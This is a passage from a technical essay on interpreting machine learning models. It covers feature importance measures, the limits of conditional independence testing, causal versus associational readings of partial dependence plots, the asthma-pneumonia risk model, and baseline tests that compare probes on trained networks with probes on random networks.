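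Permutation importance does not fully capture which features a model uses either. Suppose a model predicts f(x) = x1, but X1 is unrelated to Y or anything else. Shuffling X1 leaves the error the same, so X1 scores zero even though it is the only feature the model uses. Borgonovo and colleagues' result avoids this case by assuming perfect prediction. To find out whether a model ignores a feature, we have to look at the model's outputs as well as its errors.

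### Why conditional independence is hard to test

The conditional null is at least a clear hypothesis about the data, but data alone may not be enough to test it. A valid test at the 5% level must wrongly report an association at most 5% of the time, whatever conditionally independent process produced the data. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that when the variables held fixed are continuous, any test that meets this standard also detects a real association at most 5% of the time, at any sample size. With continuous features, no two patients match exactly, so a test has to compare similar patients on the assumption that they behave similarly, and the theorem allows for processes in which they don't.

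Shuffling gives a valid test of ordinary independence. Conditional independence can also be tested if the other features take only a few values, because an analyst can test within each group of rows that share those values. It can also be tested if the analyst knows the distribution of X_j given the other features. Otherwise, the analyst has to make an assumption that doesn't come from the data. Shah and Peters propose predicting both X_j and Y from the other features and checking whether the prediction errors are correlated, which works if both predictions are accurate enough.

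The conditional rows of the table assume that the analyst can draw from the true distribution of X_j given the other features, but in practice software has to estimate that distribution. Borgonovo and colleagues, for example, guarantee their own conditional samplers only when the features follow a Gaussian copula. Hooker and Mentch later added the phrase "There Is No Free Variable Importance" to their paper's title. Conditional importance needs a model of the features, and LOCO needs a second model of the outcome.

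The theorem is a worst-case result. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* argues that it does not seem to explain why popular tests often fail in practice, and looks for the causes in how those tests work.

### Five ways to be irrelevant

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, supply what Watson's pair lacks. They define five senses in which a feature can be irrelevant, only one of which is about a particular prediction function:

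- Functional: changing X_j never changes f(x), whatever the other inputs are.
- Marginal: X_j is independent of Y. (This is weaker than Watson's marginal null, which also requires independence from the other features.)
- Conditional: X_j is independent of Y given the other features.
- Risk-based: the best model of a chosen type predicts equally well without X_j.
- Causal: setting X_j to different values from outside would not change the distribution of Y.

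Some of these notions of irrelevance coincide under strict conditions. Functional and conditional irrelevance agree if f is the exact rule that produces Y, with no noise, and the other features never determine X_j (plus some technical conditions). Risk-based and conditional irrelevance agree if the chosen type of model is flexible enough to include the true distribution and the loss evaluates that whole distribution. Marginal and conditional irrelevance can differ even when the features are independent of one another. In the XOR example, each coin toss is irrelevant alone but determines the result once we know the other.

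Raskutti and colleagues then simulated ten mechanisms, each with six structured features and twelve of pure noise, and measured how much of its total score each method gave to irrelevant features. Their classification of the structured features is:

| Mechanism | Features in question | Irrelevant in these senses |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, quadratic, pairwise products (three mechanisms) | All six | None |
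| XOR-like parity | All six | Marginal |
| Correlated proxies | The proxies | Conditional, risk-based, functional, causal |
| Hidden confounders | All six | Causal |
| Mediated chains | Those before the last link | Conditional, risk-based, functional |
| Redundant pairs | The copies | Conditional, risk-based, causal |
| Quadratic proxies | The proxies | Conditional, functional, causal |
| Features that affect only the spread of Y | The spread features | Risk-based, functional |

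Permutation importance and the other methods that probe a prediction function were applied to the true function instead of a fitted one, while LOCO and the Shapley-based scores trained new models. This separates the senses of irrelevance from fitting errors. It also means the permutation results don't include the forest's behaviour in corners without data or the surplus term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2, which arise only when someone trains a model.

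In the redundant pairs, the response depends on the average of a feature and its near-copy. Permutation importance scored the copies highly because the function uses them. LOCO scored both members of each pair very low because either could replace the other, and the real features scored about as low as the noise. An analyst who deleted every feature with a low LOCO score would remove both members and lose the signal. The classification is only approximate here, because a copy with any noise of its own adds a little information. The copy also enters the equation for the response, so changing it from outside would change the response.

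Features in real data can be just as redundant. Raskutti and colleagues also applied twelve methods to data on 300 molecular features from 461 breast tumours. The median feature's strongest correlation with another feature was 0.72. One method that tracks changes in the model's output rated the protein beta-catenin highly, but a test of conditional association did not detect it. A microRNA scored high on conditional methods, although the model's average prediction barely changed with it. A biologist using these scores to decide which molecule to study next would choose differently depending on the method.

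The mediated chains show how a feature's importance for prediction can differ from its causal effect. In each chain, the first feature drives the second, the second drives the third, and only the third acts directly on the outcome. Permutation importance gives the first two exactly zero because the true function does not use them, although changing either would change the outcome. Sage, a Shapley method that divides predictive performance among features, did credit them, and it did worse than every other method by the conditional standard. It averages over the orders in which features can be added, and an earlier feature still improves prediction when it is added before the last one. MinSHAP, a variant that uses a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average, avoided this, but it gave zero to every feature in the parity mechanism, where a feature does not improve prediction until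 its partner is added.

The hidden-confounder mechanism has the same problem as the example of Jack's heart rate. Unobserved variables drive both the six features and the outcome, so the features are relevant in every sense except the causal one. If the noise is normally distributed, a process in which the six features did cause the outcome could generate exactly the same data, so nobody could tell the two processes apart using an importance score computed from those data.

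## When a fact about the model supports a claim about the world

An importance score cannot distinguish a cause from a hidden confounder, but an explanation may still support a weaker claim about the world. In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) show how, starting with the difference between auditing a model and using it for scientific inference. An auditor distrusts the model and has something to check it against, such as known answers or a legal standard, while a scientist trusts the model and hopes to learn something new from it.

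An auditor may therefore care about single weights, or about how the model behaves on patients who could not exist. A scientist can use only those properties of the model that correspond to something in the world. Freiesleben and colleagues advise scientists to audit a model first and to rely on it only after several rounds of checking and improvement.

### Five steps from a question to an answer

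In their example, a researcher called Laura wants to know how pupils' language skills relate to their skills in mathematics. She has data from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. A straight line fitted to the Portuguese grade alone has a slope of 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.91. If the relationship really is a straight line, that number is an estimate of something about pupils. But the line predicts poorly, with a mean squared error of 16.0 on test data. A neural network that uses all the features brings this down to 8.9, so the typical error falls from about four grade points to three. No single weight in the network means anything about pupils, however, so Laura has to study its behaviour as a whole. She does this in five steps:

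1. **State the question as a quantity.** Laura wants E[Y | X_p], the average mathematics grade Y among pupils with a given Portuguese grade X_p.
2. **Check that the best possible predictor could answer it.** For squared error, the best predictor is m(x) = E[Y | X = x], the average grade given all the features. Averaging m over the pupils who share a Portuguese grade gives E[m(X) | X_p] = E[Y | X_p], so the answer is yes, provided that she knows how the other features vary with that grade. If she had trained the network on absolute error, m would be a median, and this step would fail.
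3. **Apply the same operation to the fitted model.** This gives E[f(X) | X_p = x_p], which statisticians call a conditional partial dependence plot. The operation is continuous, so if f is close to m, the answer is close to the true one.
4. **Estimate the result from the available data.**
5. **Quantify the uncertainty.**

For the fourth step, Laura adds six copies of the data, with every Portuguese grade shifted up or down by one, two or three points. She then averages the network's predictions for all the records that now have a given grade. The shifts reflect her belief that grades are noisy, since pupils have good and bad days and teachers mark inconsistently. But the average for grade 12 now includes pupils whose original grade was anywhere from 9 to 15, with their other features unchanged. This is a compromise between conditional and marginal sampling, and wider shifts would bring it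 closer to marginal. Freiesleben and colleagues treat the estimate as unbiased, which generally requires pupils a few points apart to be alike in their other features.

The fifth step separates two errors. Model error is the difference between the answer from the best predictor m and the answer from the fitted model f. Estimation error is the difference between the exact answer for f and the estimate that Laura computes from a finite number of pupils. More pupils at the fourth step would reduce the estimation error but not the model error, which is the source of most of the uncertainty in the example.

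Laura can estimate part of the model error by retraining on resampled data and measuring how much the curve changes. This captures variance but not bias, so her confidence intervals also depend on the learning algorithm being unbiased, meaning that its models must average to m over all the training sets it might receive. Freiesleben and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable. It is also doubtful for many popular algorithms, including the Lasso, which are designed to accept some bias in order to reduce variance.

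Given these assumptions, the estimates are reliable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, where mathematics grades rise with Portuguese grades. Few pupils have grades outside that range, so the true average there could be far from the curve.

Laura could have answered this question by averaging the real mathematics grades of pupils with each Portuguese grade, and Freiesleben and colleagues do not claim that she needed machine learning. They recommend it when the features are easy to collect but the outcome is hard to measure or lies in the future, so that a model can predict the missing outcomes. They advise using another method if it would give a more reliable answer.

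### Why an association is not enough

Laura's curve describes pupils, but she can't tell from it whether tutoring in Portuguese would raise their mathematics grades. The curve could look the same if attentive parents improved both grades and neither skill affected the other.

Freiesleben and colleagues agree with Watson that conditional methods can describe the world, but object that he treats the results as causal, when without further assumptions they reveal only associations. Their objection applies to his contrast between the two sampling camps, but is less fair to his practical advice, since he told analysts who want to make discoveries to build a structural causal model as well.

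An example shows how much the missing assumptions matter. Let X and M be standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and let Y = M. The model f(x, m) = m predicts Y perfectly. Two different causal structures could produce exactly the same data. In a chain, X → M → Y, X might be the dose of a drug, M its concentration in the blood, and Y the response. In a fork, X ← M → Y, M causes both X and Y.

An ordinary partial dependence plot uses marginal sampling. It sets X to a chosen value in every record, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the predictions.

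| Quantity | Chain | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional importance of X | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of the ordinary partial dependence plot for X | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of the conditional partial dependence plot for X | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average change in Y if someone raises X by 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the chain, X causes Y but has zero conditional importance, as do the early features in the mediated chains that Raskutti and colleagues simulated. The conditional plot gives the correct causal effect in the chain, and the ordinary plot gives it in the fork. Which plot is correct depends on the direction of the arrows, which we can't determine from the data, so we can't simply say that conditional methods describe the world and marginal methods describe the model.

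*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) calls what the ordinary plot shows a "natural direct effect", the change in the model's output when X changes and the other features keep their original values. The paper also proposes a total dependence plot, which first lets the change in X alter M, according to a causal model that the analyst supplies. Its slope would be 0.8 in the chain and 0 in the fork. Like causal Shapley values, both plots describe effects on the prediction. They also describe effects on Y here only because f is the mechanism that produces Y.

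### What would license a causal reading

Randomisation is the most direct way to support a claim about the world. Assigning the dose by coin toss rules out the fork, so any systematic difference in response between the groups is an effect of the dose. But it doesn't make every explanation causal. If the model also has M as an input, its predictions still won't depend on the dose, so the ordinary plot for the dose will still be flat.

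Without an experiment, the analyst needs a causal diagram. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that the formula for an ordinary partial dependence plot is the same as Judea Pearl's "back-door adjustment" for estimating causal effects. If C stands for all the features other than X, the two formulas are:

- Partial dependence: E_C[ f(x, C) ]
- Back-door adjustment: E[Y | do(X = x)] = E_C[ E(Y | X = x, C) ]

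They agree if f correctly predicts the average of Y given the features. The adjustment itself is valid if C satisfies two conditions, together called the back-door criterion:

- No feature in C is a descendant of X, meaning something that X affects directly or indirectly.
- C blocks every back-door path, which is a path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X.

In the fork, M blocks the back-door path X ← M → Y, so the flat plot is the correct causal answer. In the chain, M is a descendant of X and should not be in C. Adding every available feature isn't safe in general, because holding fixed a common effect of two variables can create an association between them and open a blocked path.

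The back-door formula also averages over the marginal distribution of C, so it may require predictions for combinations of inputs that rarely or never occur. The objection about impossible inputs therefore applies to causal uses of the plot too, and a good score on ordinary test data does not guarantee that f is accurate for those inputs.

Zhao and Hastie tried the method on house prices in 506 areas around Boston, with three kinds of model. Prices hardly changed as nitric oxide pollution rose to about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, and then dropped. To read this as causal, they assumed that pollution does not cause any of the other features and that those features block every back-door path. They consider the first assumption quite reasonable, but one of the features is the percentage of lower-class residents, and pollution may affect who chooses to live in an area. They leave open whether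 the drop is causal or due to remaining confounders.

Freiesleben and colleagues mention two other cases in which a causal reading can work. Either the features are causally independent of one another and cause the outcome, or the training data include interventions and the model learns to predict accurately under them.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia case involves all three targets: the model, an association and a causal effect. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trace it to a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A rule-learning program in that project learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying, an association produced by the prompt intensive care they received.

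Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct its asthma weight by hand. They could have repaired the networks too, but they had no way of knowing what other patterns of this kind the networks contained. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a model made of separately plotted terms to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and they suspect faster or more aggressive care was again the reason.

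"Asthma lowers the risk" correctly describes the model and an association in the records. Whether it is true as a causal claim depends on the care that patients with asthma receive. As long as hospitals rush these patients to intensive care, asthma may well lower their overall risk of death by getting them better treatment. According to Caruana and colleagues, their risk is much higher without hospital care.

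A hospital deciding whom to send home needs a different quantity again, P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)), which involves intervening on care, not on asthma. The 46 features don't include whether a patient went to intensive care, so no scheme for sampling those features could supply this probability. A randomised trial could, but Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising care to collect better data is usually unethical.

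Other users need the association itself. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, said the pneumonia model was good for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients under the care they actually receive.

### Is the causal model always the ground truth?

The insurer's case supports Watson's view that the purpose of a question determines its target. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues instead that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". He says researchers disagree about explanations because they have neglected a ground truth that exists, the causal model of the relevant system. He sorts their questions into six types, two each about data, models and individual decisions. He proves that knowing the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six, and that using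 any other causal model leads to a wrong answer to at least one.

The theorems establish less than they seem to. Karimi defines a correct answer as one that agrees with the true causal model, so it follows almost immediately that knowing the model is sufficient to answer correctly. The second theorem assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions, which is nearly its conclusion. The theorems also don't show that every question requires the whole causal model. Laura and the insurer, for example, only need to know the joint distribution of the features and the outcome.

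In proving the second theorem, Karimi also mixes up the two targets that Watson separated. He says questions about a model's workings concern the model's own causal structure, but he cites hidden confounders and reverse causation when he argues that we need causal knowledge to find out how a model turns inputs into outputs. Those problems make it harder to learn about the world from records, but they don't prevent anyone from running f on a new input.

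Karimi's case is much stronger when people intend to act on an explanation. A rejected loan applicant may ask what would get the loan approved, and a program that looks for the smallest change that would reverse f's decision might suggest a higher level of education. But a degree takes years and may change the applicant's salary, so the next application will differ from the one the program considered. The applicant's question is about f, but a useful answer requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances. Karimi also expects causal explanations to hold up better when conditions change, because a change usually affects one mechanism and leaves the others intact. If hospitals stopped giving priority to patients with asthma, the association between asthma and survival could disappear, but asthma would still affect the lungs in the same way.

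Watson's view works better for audits. A regulator who wants to know whether f uses an applicant's race can test f directly, without a theory of how race affects income. But checking for fairness is too broad a purpose to determine the target. Raskutti and colleagues show that different definitions of fairness require a protected attribute such as race to be irrelevant in different senses. Demographic parity, for example, requires the predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute. A model that never receives the attribute can violate this through correlated features, so it could pass an audit for direct use of the attribute but fail one for demographic parity.

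The two positions are closer than they appear. Watson also treats questions about both the model and the world as causal. Karimi calls his theorems a "normative ideal" and concedes that the causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on what the user wants to do. The choice of which system is relevant also depends on the purpose. Once a user has specified a system and an intervention, Karimi is right that there is a causal fact the explanation can get right or wrong. A user who only wants predictions under unchanged conditions does not need the causal model.

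### Explanations of untrained networks

The reverse error is to mistake a fact about the data or the explanation method for something the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the large number of tests, parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to emotion. Similarly, a machine learning explanation method can find a plausible explanation in a network whose weights are random. Earlier studies had reported this for several methods, including heat maps that are supposed to show which parts of an image mattered.

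The paper's experiments use probes, simple models trained to predict some property from a network's internal activity. One set of probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using the activity of BERT, a language model. They did much better than chance at every layer. But when the researchers trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the results for the trained model were not statistically distinguishable from those for the copies at any layer. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, and the probe itself can learn which words go with a positive review.

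In a test on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. A third test used Pythia-160m, another language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The initial representations of the words already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Copies that kept these representations but had random layers after them did slightly worse. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the copies, so training had improved the predictions.

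The proposed remedy is to make this comparison a formal test. A researcher scores the explanation of the trained network, repeats the whole analysis on B random networks, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. A test at the 5% level can still accept up to 5% of findings from random networks, and running it on many layers makes a false positive more likely. The paper's claim that no dead-salmon results can remain if the comparison randomises all the weights is therefore too strong.

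The experiments support the narrower conclusion that random guessing is a poor baseline for a probe, because a probe can beat it using information that was already in the network's input. They do not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, since a more sensitive test might have found a difference. Passing the test would show only that a probe can extract more of the information after the network is trained, not that the network uses it. None of the three experiments tested Shapley values or feature importance scores. For attribution methods, the paper suggests scoring an explanation by how well it matches the effects of real interventions on the network.

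Comparison with random networks also does not solve the problem that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, which the paper considers the deeper problem. In the paper's smallest example, the input is 0 or 1, two internal components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If we switch off B, the output is still correct, so A alone seems to produce it. If we switch off A instead, B alone appears to produce it. The two explanations are equally simple, so we cannot choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

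More interventions can show which explanation is right. If A alone determined the output, forcing A to 0 while B ran normally would always make the output 0, but the output still follows the input. A researcher can intervene this way on any component of a network, whereas Dr. Jill cannot do so on Jack's body. But in a large network with many redundant pathways, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the explanations.
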